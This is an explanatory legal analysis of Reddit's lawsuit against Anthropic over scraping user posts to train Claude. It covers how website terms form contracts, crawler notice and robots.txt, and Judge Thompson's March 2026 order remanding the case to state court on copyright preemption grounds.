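# Why a federal judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement

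## How website terms become a contract, and what a remand order decides

*Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* is a lawsuit about scraping, the automated copying of content from web pages. Reddit runs one of the largest collections of discussion forums on the internet, and Anthropic makes the AI model Claude. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers (programs that request web pages automatically, also known as bots) had copied users' posts to train Claude. Its first claim was breach of contract. Reddit argued that the contract was its user agreement, the terms it publishes for anyone who accesses or uses its services. Anthropic moved the case to federal court. In March 2026 US District Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court and wrote in her order that the two companies were "contractually bound" by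 the user agreement.

Reddit pleaded that using its site means accepting its terms, and Judge Thompson accepted that theory as pleaded, in a procedural order about which court should hear the case. At that point, no court had tested the theory on evidence of what Anthropic's crawlers did or what Anthropic knew. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Thompson signed the order on Saturday 28 March 2026 and that it went onto the docket on 30 March. Law firms published commentary in April, including Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), which described the ruling as significant for the AI industry but added that how such claims would ultimately fare "remains to be seen".

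### What a contract claim needs

A plaintiff who sues for breach of contract in California must prove the contract, the plaintiff's own performance (or an excuse for not performing), the defendant's breach, and the resulting damage. This test comes from a 2014 appeal, *Richman v. Hartley*, and appears in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (2025), the state's model jury instruction. For the last element, the instruction requires jurors to find both that the plaintiff suffered harm and that the breach was a substantial factor in causing it, meaning more than a slight or theoretical one.

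Everything else hangs on the first element. A visitor who never entered a contract cannot breach it, however much copying took place.

Under section 1550 of the California Civil Code (2023 edition), in force since 1872, a contract requires parties capable of contracting, their consent, a lawful object and "a sufficient cause or consideration". Consideration is the thing of value that each side gives for the other's promise. Lawyers usually describe the process as an offer by one side and an acceptance by the other. In those terms, a website's owner offers its pages on stated conditions, and a visitor accepts by using them. Ballon (2024), in *Mobile and Internet Contract Formation and Enforcement*, notes that a visitor's conduct in accessing a site can count as acceptance, and that the access itself may supply the consideration. In theory, then, a contract can form without anyone signing or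 clicking anything.

Consent is the harder part. Under section 1565 of the same code (2010 edition), it must be free, mutual and communicated by each party to the other. California judges apply an objective standard, looking at the parties' outward words and acts. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California, repeated this standard in *Ramirez v. Trusper*. Under it, a visitor who clicks "I agree" consents to the terms even if they privately intend to ignore them.

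But an act shows agreement only if the person had some way of knowing that there was something to agree to, so opening a web page does not by itself show agreement. Under section 1589 of the California Civil Code (2026 edition), a person who voluntarily takes the benefit of a transaction consents to the obligations that come with it, so far as that person knows the facts or ought to know them. A crawler's operator plainly benefits from the pages it takes, so the parties in a scraping case are likely to fight about whether the operator knew, or ought to have known, of the conditions attached to those pages. The law calls this the question of notice.

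### Clickwrap, sign-in wrap and browsewrap

Lawyers sort online terms by what the visitor has to do.

With clickwrap, the visitor accepts the terms by clicking a button or ticking a box that says so. For example, a banking app may require a new user to tick "I agree to the terms and conditions" before continuing.

A sign-in wrap is a notice, with no separate box to tick, that visitors accept the linked terms by signing up, logging in or buying. A typical example is buying a gym subscription online, which is roughly what happened in the Ninth Circuit case *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025). The buyer went through four web pages without being required to read the terms. The judges held that neither the landing page nor the first screen after it gave her reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms.

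With browsewrap, a website doesn't require visitors to do anything to accept its terms. For example, a person looks up a recipe, reads it and leaves. A small grey "Terms of use" link at the bottom of the page leads to a statement that anyone who uses the site accepts the terms.

Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, ranks the three by how readily American courts enforce them, with clickwrap first and browsewrap last. Browsewrap is by far the most common, so most of the web's bans on scraping are in the form courts are least likely to enforce. Reddit's lawyers wrote in its *Motion to Remand* (2025) that Anthropic accepted the user agreement each time it or its bot "accessed or logged on to" the platform. Logging on would look something like a sign-in wrap, but access without an account is browsewrap.

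Ballon regards the labels as poor stand-ins for the real distinction, which is between express assent (the visitor said yes) and implied assent (the visitor acted as if they had). Implied assent depends on one of two kinds of notice.

Actual notice means the party knew of the terms. A visitor might have opened and read them, or received a letter from the site's lawyers quoting them. In that case, the size of the link doesn't matter.

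A visitor who did not know about a website's terms has inquiry notice of them if the site showed them so clearly that a reasonable visitor would have noticed. In *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), a case about a website's sign-in wrap, the Ninth Circuit applied a two-part test under California law: the site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the visitor must then do something that unambiguously shows assent. The court found no contract under that test. A bare link in a footer usually fails it too, for reasons explained in a leading case about the bookseller Barnes & Noble.

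The type of assent matters for Reddit in practice. Ballon observes that express assent can sometimes settle a contract dispute at the outset, whereas a dispute over implied assent may need a trial. Proof that the other side knew of the terms is usually in its files and its employees' memories. A plaintiff normally obtains that evidence through discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial, but a defendant may contest the contract before any discovery has taken place.

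### What a crawler fetches, and what it never displays

The law of notice developed for people looking at a screen. Judges ask about font size, colour, and how close the link to the terms is to the button. It is unclear how these questions apply when the visitor is a program.

A crawler starts with a list of web addresses and sends a request to the first one's server. The request normally includes a short text identifying the crawler. The server sends back the page as code, which contains the page's text, instructions for laying it out and the addresses of any links. A browser would use this code to display the page on a screen, but a crawler can simply store the text, add the links to its list and send the next request. It may repeat this process millions of times with nobody watching. A banner announcing the site's terms, however large, reaches the crawler as a few more lines of code and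 may never be displayed. The terms themselves are usually on a separate page, which a crawler collecting only forum posts does not need to request.

As Atkinson points out, some crawlers can fill in forms and even create accounts, and a bot that ticks the "I agree" box has done just what a human customer does. Most scraping, though, involves pages that anyone can open without an account or payment.

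In the ordinary case, Atkinson would treat a company as having actual notice of a site's terms if its bot copies the terms page, no matter how well hidden the link was. Atkinson argues that a bot cannot consent to anything, so unlike an employee, it cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It is a tool, and whoever deploys it is responsible for what it does, so a company receives the terms when its bot copies them. On this view, programming the crawler to skip the terms page would not help, because the company would have to know that terms exist in order to avoid them.

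The natural objection is that the crawler does not understand what it copies. Atkinson replies that people are bound by terms they click on even though they do not understand most of them. This seems right, but it does not fully answer the objection. A person who clicks "I agree" at least knows that there are terms, while an engineer whose crawler has stored a site's terms among billions of other pages may not. Treating possession of an unread copy as knowledge is a further step. Atkinson presents the argument as novel, and it also depends on showing, for each crawl, that the bot requested the terms page, which a site's server logs might record. The argument would be unnecessary if people at the company had read the terms or the site had written to complain.

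A site can also give crawlers instructions directly through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site. Koster, Illyes and colleagues set out its format in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard for a convention that Martijn Koster devised in 1994. The owner names a crawler on one line and lists below it the parts of the site that the crawler may or may not request. For example, a line naming "ExampleBot" followed by "disallow: /foo" means that ExampleBot may not request any address on the site that begins with /foo. An asterisk in place of the name covers all crawlers that have no entry of their own. Without the asterisk, the owner has to know each crawler's name, and Atkinson lists three for Anthropic alone.

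Robots.txt does not block crawlers, and one that ignores it gets the page just as a compliant one does. The standard describes its rules as ones that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization"; an owner who wants to control access should use a security measure such as a password. When Koster and colleagues write that a crawler "MUST" follow the rules, they mean that the standard requires it, not that the law does. The format also has no place for contract terms. Its rules consist of crawler names and page addresses, so a crawler could obey every line without encountering anything about commercial use. A site can still require crawlers to follow robots.txt in its terms, and Reddit says that its user agreement does this. Ignoring the file would then be a breach of contract, but only for someone whom the agreement binds.

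### Removal, remand and preemption

In the United States, state courts hear most kinds of dispute. Federal courts hear only certain kinds, mainly cases that arise under federal law and cases between citizens of different states. If a plaintiff files a case in state court that could have been filed in federal court, the defendant may move it there, a step called removal. If the federal judge concludes that the case does not belong in federal court, the judge sends it back to state court, which is called remand.

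Anthropic filed its notice of removal on 3 July 2025. It could not rely on the parties being from different states, because both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. It therefore had to show that the case arose under federal law, although Reddit had pleaded only California-law claims. Anthropic argued that four of Reddit's five claims, including the contract claim, were in substance copyright claims, which federal law governs.

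The doctrine behind the argument is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Ordinary preemption is only a defence, which a defendant can raise in whichever court has the case but can't use to change courts. Under complete preemption, a federal statute displaces state law so thoroughly that a claim pleaded under state law counts as a federal one, and the defendant can remove it to federal court. Complete preemption is rare. Reddit told the court that the Supreme Court had recognised it in just three federal statutes, on labour relations, employee benefits and the interest that national banks charge, and that the Ninth Circuit had never decided whether the Copyright Act was another.

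Trial judges in the region have borrowed the test for ordinary preemption to decide the point. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) sets out its two parts. The material must be of a kind that copyright covers, and the state-law right the plaintiff asserts must be equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce a work. A state claim is not preempted if the plaintiff must prove an extra element that makes the claim different in kind from a copyright claim. Judge Thompson found that the first part was met but the second was not.

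To decide which court should hear the case, Judge Thompson had to determine whether Reddit's contract claim was really a copyright claim. Unlike a copyright, which applies to everyone, a contract binds only the parties to it. She therefore had to consider what the user agreement was supposed to require of Anthropic, but she did not have to decide, on evidence, whether Anthropic had ever agreed to it.

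The judge was hardly in a position to find Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement when ruling on remand. The party that removes a case must show that it belongs in federal court, and any doubt counts in favour of remand. The judge may also consider only the facts alleged in the complaint and the information in the notice of removal, a rule that Reddit itself cited in asking for the remand. She therefore could not consider server logs or testimony about what Anthropic's engineers knew, which a court could use to determine whether Anthropic had notice of the terms.

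## Reddit's complaint: the user agreement, the crawler and the 100,000 visits

Reddit filed its complaint on 4 June 2025. Claims Journal (2025) gives the case number as CGC-25-625892. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), from that August, summarises the complaint paragraph by paragraph, but mistakenly dates the filing to January 2019, before Anthropic existed. Judge Thompson's order rested on the complaint's allegations.

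### From a page visit to a contract

Reddit's contract theory begins with the complaint's assertion that Reddit "prominently displayed" a link to the user agreement on its platform. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes this assertion in comments added to McCarthy's *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models*. Critics immediately disputed "prominently" because the link was far down the page.

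The linked user agreement says that users "agree to be bound by these Terms" by "accessing or using" Reddit's services, and that anyone who does not agree may not use them.

Reddit alleges that, under this clause, Anthropic accepted the terms "every time it or its agents" accessed or logged on to the platform. The complaint names these agents as Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; and his co-authors on a research paper that used Reddit posts.

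The program and the researchers on the list differ in how likely they are to have been shown Reddit's terms. A person who logs on to Reddit has an account and may have seen a notice about the terms when opening it, whereas a crawler that requests public pages usually isn't shown one. Commenting on McCarthy's post, Goldman observed that Reddit could try to show that Anthropic's employees had learned of the restrictions by opening accounts, but that it did not appear to be arguing this yet. Even if it did, Reddit would have to explain why an employee's account, perhaps a private one, binds the employer.

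If Anthropic agreed to the terms, two sections matter most. Section 3 forbids anyone to "commercially exploit" Reddit's services or content without an agreement with Reddit. Section 7, according to Mass Law Blog's *Reddit v. Anthropic* (2025), covers automated data collection. Reddit's lawyers cite the agreement's bans on scraping without "prior written consent," on crawling that does not follow the site's robots.txt file, and on using the site in ways that could overburden or impair it.

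Reddit says that Anthropic breached these terms each time it scraped content and exploited it commercially. On this account, when ClaudeBot fetches a page of posts for training, the fetch counts as both Anthropic's acceptance of the agreement and a breach of it. This is odd for a first visit, because the visitor has no chance to learn the terms and leave, but less so for the thousandth, which is one reason Reddit stresses how often the bots came.

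The ban on scraping also requires a crawler's operator to get written permission first. Anthropic's stated practice instead left it to website owners to block its crawler, ClaudeBot, if they did not want it. 404 Media's *Anthropic AI Scraper Hits iFixit's Website a Million Times in a Day* reports that Anthropic sent the reporter a blog post describing this practice in response to questions about heavy traffic on iFixit, a website of repair guides.

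### What Reddit says Anthropic did

The earliest evidence in the complaint is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a research paper that more than thirty Anthropic researchers, engineers and founders published in December 2021. It dealt partly with preference modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two texts people would rate more highly. Reddit is a convenient source of data for this because its users vote comments up or down. According to Reddit's lawyers, the researchers compared sequences of comments and labelled as "better" the one whose final comment had more upvotes. They prepared about 1.1 million pairs this way, with 11,000 for testing.

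The researchers reported that training on large public collections of such data, including Reddit comments, "significantly improves sample efficiency" when they later fine-tuned the model on small ones, meaning that it could learn from fewer examples. They also listed more than fifty subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, as having the best data, including r/todayilearned and r/changemyview, where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion.

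The paper is strong evidence that Anthropic used Reddit's posts and thought them valuable, but much weaker evidence of a contract. Reddit's theory depends on someone at Anthropic, or one of its bots, having accessed the site, and a researcher can work from a copy of Reddit posts that somebody else collected. The passages Reddit quotes don't show how the team obtained its data.

Reddit also cites Claude's answer, when asked, that its training data included Reddit posts. McCarthy put the same question to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and got the same answer. These answers add little evidence, because a language model has no list of its training data to look up and can produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true.

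The dispute became public in July 2024, when Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, accused Anthropic of exploiting Reddit's content unlawfully. Courthouse News' *Reddit sues AI startup claiming chatbot trained on stolen data* (2025) quotes Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez's reply to The Verge: "Reddit has been on our block list for web crawling since mid-May." She said Anthropic had not added any Reddit addresses to its crawler since then.

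Reddit treats this statement as an admission that Anthropic's crawler had been visiting Reddit before mid-May 2024. That is the natural reading, though a company could also block a site as a precaution. Reddit also claims the statement is false. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, it alleges that its logs for the following months recorded more than 100,000 occasions on which Anthropic's bots "accessed or attempted to access" the site.

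Reddit's lawyers left the words "or attempted to access" out of the remand motion, where they wrote that Anthropic had used its bots to access Reddit content more than 100,000 times. According to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*, Reddit tries to keep bots out by limiting how many requests one internet address can make and running systems that look for unusual traffic. Some of the 100,000 requests may therefore have failed. A bot that Reddit turns away gets no page to scrape, and it is hard to see how it has accepted an offer of access. The total might also include requests for robots.txt, which a crawler has to fetch before it can obey it.

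It is also uncertain who sent the requests. Anyone can copy the text a crawler uses to identify itself, and PPC Land reports that a lack of verification makes genuine crawling by Anthropic hard to tell from impersonation. Reddit's count also may not contradict Martinez. Anthropic runs more than one bot, and in its complaint Reddit counted visits by "ClaudeBot and other Anthropic agents", whereas Martinez spoke about web crawling. If some of the visits came from a bot that opens pages at a Claude user's request, Anthropic might say that it had never promised to stop those. This is speculation, but Anthropic's records should show which bots went to Reddit and why.

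In its claim for interference with its users' contracts, Reddit alleges that Anthropic continued to scrape after Reddit had confirmed with it that scraping violated the user agreement. This may be the most important allegation for the contract claim, because if Reddit can prove that it told Anthropic about the terms, Anthropic had actual notice of them. *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025) likewise reports the claim that Anthropic's bots kept visiting Reddit's site after Reddit had asked it to stop.

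McCarthy nevertheless found no evidence in the complaint that Anthropic knew or should have known of the agreement, and concluded that the contract claim should fail under any reasonable reading of current California law. That goes a little too far, given the allegation about the warning. But the allegation is thin, since Reddit's lawyers, in summarising it, don't say when the warning was sent, who sent it or what it contained.

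Reddit was more specific when it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, later in 2025. In that complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that it had sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter stating that Reddit prohibits commercial use of its content without an agreement, however a company obtains the data. A similar letter to Anthropic, sent before some of the visits, would support the contract claim more than log entries would.

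### How much traffic is 100,000 visits?

Reddit's count runs from Anthropic's statement in July 2024 to the filing of the complaint on 4 June 2025. That is 308 to 338 days, depending on the start date in July. Spread evenly, 100,000 visits would be roughly 300 a day, or one every five minutes. The actual rate may have been higher, because Reddit's figure is a minimum and the bots may have visited during only part of that period.

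Reddit has more than 100 million users a day. If each opened only one page, the bots' 300 daily visits would make up about 0.0003% of the traffic, and most users presumably open several. Even if all 100,000 visits had come on a single day, there would have been a thousand users for each visit. 404 Media reported that Anthropic's crawler hit iFixit a million times in one day, ten times the number of visits Reddit counted over most of a year.

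These figures make it hard to argue that the visits slowed Reddit down. Reddit claims harm to its servers, but the California Supreme Court set a high bar for such claims more than two decades ago in *Hamidi*. It held that electronic messages are not trespass if they neither damage a computer system nor impair its functioning. McCarthy complained that Reddit had not said whether it had lost 20% of its server capacity or 0.00002%. The second number was meant to sound absurd, but 300 bot visits are almost exactly 0.00002% of the daily total if Reddit's users open fifteen pages a day on average.

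The 100,000 figure does not cover crawling before mid-May 2024, which may have been much heavier. Reddit says Anthropic had been training on its users' posts since December 2021.

The number of visits matters mainly as evidence of what Anthropic knew. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged by July 2024 that it was supposed to stay away from Reddit, so it could hardly claim that it didn't know Reddit objected to later visits. It is also harder to explain 100,000 visits as a mistake than a handful, and that many visits gave Anthropic many chances to learn the site's conditions.

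Anthropic could have known that Reddit objected to crawling without knowing that it offered a contract. It could have put Reddit on its block list because of robots.txt, or as a precaution, without anyone there having read the user agreement. The block list may even help Anthropic. If its engineers had told the crawler to avoid Reddit and a fault sent it there anyway, the visits look careless and are hard to describe as acceptance of Reddit's terms. Reddit's explanation is that Anthropic said one thing and did another. A court would need evidence from inside Anthropic to choose between the two explanations.

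### Licences, losses and the other four claims

Reddit does not object to AI companies training on its users' posts if they pay. Courthouse News reports that Google agreed in February 2024 to pay $60 million a year for a licence, and that OpenAI made a similar deal that May. Reddit says Anthropic refused to make such a deal.

Among other conditions, the licences require the licensee to connect to what Reddit calls its Compliance API, an interface that automatically notifies the licensee when a user deletes a post or comment. The licensee must then delete its own copy. MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* quotes Reddit's argument that without a formal agreement it "cannot ensure that its users' deletion requests are respected".

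Someone who posts about an illness and later regrets it can have the post removed from Google's licensed dataset, but has no similar way to remove it from a copy that a crawler took without Reddit's involvement. Even then, deleting a post from a dataset does not by itself undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Goldman was also sceptical of Reddit's motives, pointing out that it presents itself as its users' champion while selling access to what they write.

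Reddit claims that the breach of contract lost it licensing revenue, raised its server costs, and made it less able to protect its users' privacy. Reddit uses content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages on computers around the world so that they load quickly. It pays these networks by the volume of content they deliver, so each page that a bot fetches adds to its bill. At 300 pages a day, the added cost would be trivial. The lost licence fees, for which Google's price is a benchmark, are probably what makes the case worth fighting.

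Reddit's other four claims use many of the same facts:

- Unjust enrichment is a fallback in case there is no contract, and alleges that Anthropic took for nothing what its competitors pay for.
- Trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's movable property, alleges that Anthropic knowingly exceeded its permission to use Reddit's servers and reduced their capacity.
- Tortious interference alleges that Anthropic made it harder for Reddit to keep the promises about privacy and deletion in its contracts with its own users.
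- Unfair competition, under a California statute, alleges unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including a false statement that the scraping had stopped.

Reddit asked for a jury trial, compensatory and punitive damages, and an order that Anthropic stop using its data and give up what it gained. The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude* reports that Reddit also wants Anthropic to delete the AI models and datasets that contain Reddit's content.

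### Why Reddit did not sue for copyright infringement

Most lawsuits over AI training data are about copyright. Reddit could not easily sue for copyright infringement because it does not own most of what appears on its site. Under section 5 of the user agreement, people who post on Reddit keep the copyright in their posts and give Reddit a non-exclusive licence, which lets Reddit use the posts but not stop others from using them.

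Mass Law Blog describes three obstacles to a copyright claim. Reddit lacks the ownership interest needed to sue for infringement of its users' posts. Someone would also have to register the copyrights before suing, which would be prohibitively expensive for millions of comments. And Anthropic could plead fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. O'Brien notes that Anthropic had already told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that the way it trained Claude was a "quintessentially lawful use of materials", because it copied text to analyse it statistically.

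A contract claim avoids these problems. Reddit does not have to own a post to enforce a promise not to scrape it, and its lawyers told the court that it was "not claiming any copyright ownership rights" in the data. They compared the case to one about stealing from a bookshop, arguing that whether a company may steal books is a separate question from whether it may train AI on books it acquired lawfully. The comparison assumes that the taking was wrongful, which is the point in dispute, since Anthropic copied pages that were open to the public. The contract claim depends on a promise not to scrape those pages, which Anthropic may never have made.

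Anthropic's lawyers said that Reddit had relabelled a copyright claim. MLex's *Anthropic argues for keeping Reddit data scraping lawsuit in federal court* (2025) quotes their argument that the suit was about copying user posts without paying licence fees: "That is a quintessential copyright claim." Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, similarly said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* that Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight because such claims "are harder to prove".

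On the day Reddit sued, Anthropic told reporters that it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself "vigorously". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said Reddit would rather reach an agreement than go through a long lawsuit. The two companies tried mediation on 1 August 2025 but did not settle.

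## The March 2026 order: what Judge Thompson found and on what basis

After mediation failed in August 2025, Reddit and Anthropic resumed arguing over which court should hear their case. Judge Thompson ruled on that question in a 12-page order whose only practical effect was to send the case back to San Francisco Superior Court. Her statement that the two companies were contractually bound is one step in the order's analysis of copyright preemption, so its weight depends on what that step required her to decide.

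### From removal to remand

Anthropic argued in its July 2025 notice of removal, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025), that four of Reddit's five claims, one of them only in part, were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright". The argument left out trespass to chattels, but Anthropic did not need to cover every claim, because if even one had counted as federal, the judge could have kept the related state claims under supplemental jurisdiction. Reddit asked the court not to keep them in that case.

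On the day of removal, the companies jointly asked for a pause to mediate, and the court stayed the case until 15 August. Reddit moved for remand on 29 August. Anthropic opposed the motion in September. In a passage quoted by Bloomberg Government, it wrote that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change "the gravamen of Reddit's suit", meaning its real substance.

The case was then before a different judge, Susan Illston, which gave Reddit a small advantage. In *Yu v. ByteDance* (2023), Judge Illston had ruled that copyright law did not preempt a claim that a company's bots scraped competitors' websites in breach of their terms. Reddit cited that decision to her, but by March 2026 the case had passed to Judge Thompson.

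On Friday 20 March, Judge Thompson issued a tentative ruling, a draft that shows the lawyers a judge's reasoning before they argue. According to MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026), she wrote that Reddit's content "may fall within the broad subject matter of copyright", but that none of Reddit's claims sought to enforce rights equivalent to copyright. Her main reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit's Bid to Remand Anthropic Scraping Suit Has Tentative Nod* (2026), were that Reddit alleged Anthropic had broken its rules and exploited users' personal data without their consent.

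The lawyers argued the point the following Tuesday, 24 March. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether a ban on scraping is enough to distinguish Reddit's claims from copyright claims. Anthropic's counsel, Ragesh Tangri of Morrison & Foerster, argued that scraping data is equivalent to copying it. Judge Thompson pressed him on this and seemed reluctant to change her mind. She signed the final order that Saturday, with the same result. Almost nine months after the removal, Anthropic had still not had to answer Reddit's complaint on the merits.

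### What section 301 asks

Anthropic needed complete preemption because it is the exception to the well-pleaded complaint rule. Under that rule, a case arises under federal law only if a federal question appears in the plaintiff's complaint, so a plaintiff can normally stay in state court by pleading only state claims. A defendant who expects to win on a federal defence still has to raise it in state court. The Supreme Court wrote in *Caterpillar v. Williams* (1987) that the plaintiff "would be master of nothing" if raising such a defence were enough to move the case to federal court.

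Judges in the region apply a two-part test that comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act. The second part compares the state-law right with copyright's exclusive rights, which include the rights to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies and display it in public.

A state right is equivalent if someone can violate it merely by doing one of those things. A state law against copying a poem without the poet's permission would be an example. A claim with an extra element can still be equivalent. Requiring that the copying be deliberate, for instance, would normally not make the claim different enough, because it would still be about copying.

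Judge Thompson took the test from *Grosso v. Miramax* (2004), in which a screenwriter alleged that a film studio had used his ideas for a poker film without paying him. The Ninth Circuit let his contract claim proceed because he alleged that the studio had broken an implied promise to pay for the ideas, which is different from copying a script.

Anthropic also bore the burden of proof, and Rijo quotes the judge's reminder that a federal court must refuse jurisdiction "if there is any doubt as to the right of removal". Reddit could therefore win remand even if it was unclear whether its claims differed from copyright claims.

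Anthropic won the first part of the test. After describing Reddit's forums, posts, comments and votes, Judge Thompson concluded that its content "likely satisfies the first prong". She relied on *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that commercial websites are copyrightable, and on *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), in which a trial judge found that a website compiling existing material can be original enough for copyright. Reddit doesn't own its users' posts, but that didn't matter here because this part of the test concerns the type of material, not who holds the rights.

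### The contract claim

Judge Thompson made the "contractually bound" statement when applying the second part of the test. According to Loeb & Loeb, she found that the user agreement bound the two companies and imposed duties different in kind from those under the Copyright Act. She pointed to its restrictions on particular "methods of access" and its rules against conduct that impairs Reddit's technical infrastructure. Crowell & Moring add that she also found the agreement's restriction on scraping data for commercial use different in kind.

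Loeb & Loeb quote the judge as calling the duties "quantitatively different" from those under copyright law, whereas Crowell & Moring write "qualitatively". The legal test is qualitative, so an agreement with more or stricter duties than the Copyright Act would still fail it if they were all duties not to copy. The error is probably the judge's own, since Loeb & Loeb were quoting her and Crowell & Moring were paraphrasing. It doesn't affect the result, because both firms also quote her using "qualitatively" elsewhere in the order.

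Her distinction makes sense when conduct falls under only one of the two sets of rules. Someone who retypes a Reddit thread into a book may infringe the posters' copyrights without scraping anything. A bot that requests pages so fast that the site slows down, then discards them, breaks the rule against overburdening Reddit without exploiting anyone's writing. But an ordinary visit by ClaudeBot falls under both sets, because the bot is automated and Reddit's complaint is about what it copied.

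This was the strength of Anthropic's argument. Rijo reports that, according to the hearing transcript, Anthropic's counsel agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. This concession may have helped his case, although it looks damaging, because if bots may enter and read the site but not scrape it, what the agreement forbids begins to look like copying. The transcript became freely available only on 1 July, well after the law firms had published their first comments on the order.

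Precedent mostly favoured Reddit. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, against the game's terms, the Ninth Circuit wrote that the Copyright Act's preemption clause "usually does not affect private contracts". In *Ryan v. Editions Limited West* (2015), it wrote that a contract claim generally has the extra element needed to survive preemption. Reddit's lawyers also cited appeals courts elsewhere in the country, and wrote that nearly all those with a published opinion on the question agreed.

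The word "published" excludes an awkward case, *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a song lyrics website, had sued Google in a New York state court for copying lyrics in breach of its terms of service. Google moved the case to federal court, and the trial judge refused to send it back. The federal appeals court for New York held that copyright law preempted the contract claim, in an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. Like Reddit, Genius did not own the copyright in most of what it displayed. The cases differ in that Reddit's terms contain rules about server load and robots.txt, and the New York appeals court had already accepted that the Copyright Act can completely preempt a state claim, a question the Ninth Circuit has left open.

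Reddit also pointed out that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *MDY* that strangers to a contract "may do as they please". Reddit told the court that it wanted only to enforce its contract with Anthropic.

But the distinction is harder to defend for a browsewrap than for a negotiated contract. Reddit's lawyers wrote in the same motion that its agreement and privacy policy govern "all visitors, human and 'bot' alike". If opening a page makes someone a party, the only people not bound are those who have never visited Reddit, and they have nothing from the site to copy. The agreement then works much like a right enforceable against everyone. World of Warcraft players had at least clicked to accept the game's terms. The less Reddit must prove about what a visitor knew and agreed to, the more its contract resembles copyright, which Reddit says it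 is not asserting.

Whether Anthropic assented to the user agreement has some bearing on preemption as well as on breach of contract. Judge Thompson could still leave that question for later, because a contract claim differs from an infringement claim in requiring the plaintiff to prove that a contract exists, whether or not the plaintiff can eventually do so.

### The other four claims

Judge Thompson reached the same result on every other claim, although she was less strict with some of them than the test seems to require.

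On unjust enrichment, Judge Thompson relied on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, violated limits on access and misrepresented its compliance. Other courts have been less receptive to such claims. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes a decision in which Judge Stein confirmed earlier rulings that the Copyright Act preempts unjust enrichment claims about training language models. The two results are compatible if Reddit's claim depends on how Anthropic got the posts. If the claim instead depends on Anthropic profiting from text it copied without paying, Judge Stein's approach fits better.

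She found trespass to chattels not preempted for the same reasons, although Anthropic had never argued that it was.

The tortious interference claim concerned Reddit's promises to its own users. Judge Thompson accepted that Reddit was trying to protect their privacy, which has little to do with reproducing or distributing a work. This is probably Reddit's strongest argument against preemption, because a user who deletes a post may want it to disappear even if nobody could own a copyright in it.

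A business practice breaches California's unfair competition statute if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and Judge Thompson found an extra element for each. For unlawfulness, she relied on the alleged trespass and interference. For fraud, she pointed to Reddit's allegation that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it. Her reasoning on unfairness is weaker, at least as Loeb & Loeb describe it, because she relied on the allegation that Anthropic had misappropriated Reddit's content, which is close to what copyright already covers.

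### What "the Court finds" means here

The order drew wider interest because of one statement, which Rijo quotes as "the Court finds that Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". The statement does not settle whether a contract existed, as the same finding after a trial would, because this was a remand order and the judge could consider only the complaint and the notice of removal.

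At the hearing, Anthropic's counsel described Reddit's theory as "an allegation of a bargain", distinguishing it from a fact. Judge Thompson nevertheless wrote "finds" in her order a few days later. Other parts of the order suggest that she was using the word loosely rather than deliberately rejecting his point.

The clearest sign is what Judge Thompson wrote about tortious interference. According to Rijo, she said that Reddit had "met its burden of proof" by showing that Anthropic had deliberately interfered with Reddit's agreements with its users. But Anthropic, not Reddit, had the burden of proof on this motion. Reddit also hadn't proved anything about what Anthropic knew or intended, because no witness had testified and neither side had obtained the other's documents. Read literally, her sentence would settle the hardest factual questions in a claim that Anthropic had not yet answered.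 It makes sense only if it means that Reddit had alleged enough to show that this was not a copyright claim. The "contractually bound" sentence is best read the same way.

The judge wrote that Anthropic "allegedly misappropriated Reddit's content and data for its own use", according to Crowell & Moring. But in her conclusion she wrote, without that qualification, that each claim arises from violations of contractual restrictions and "affirmative misrepresentations made by Anthropic". Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) describes the violations as "alleged".

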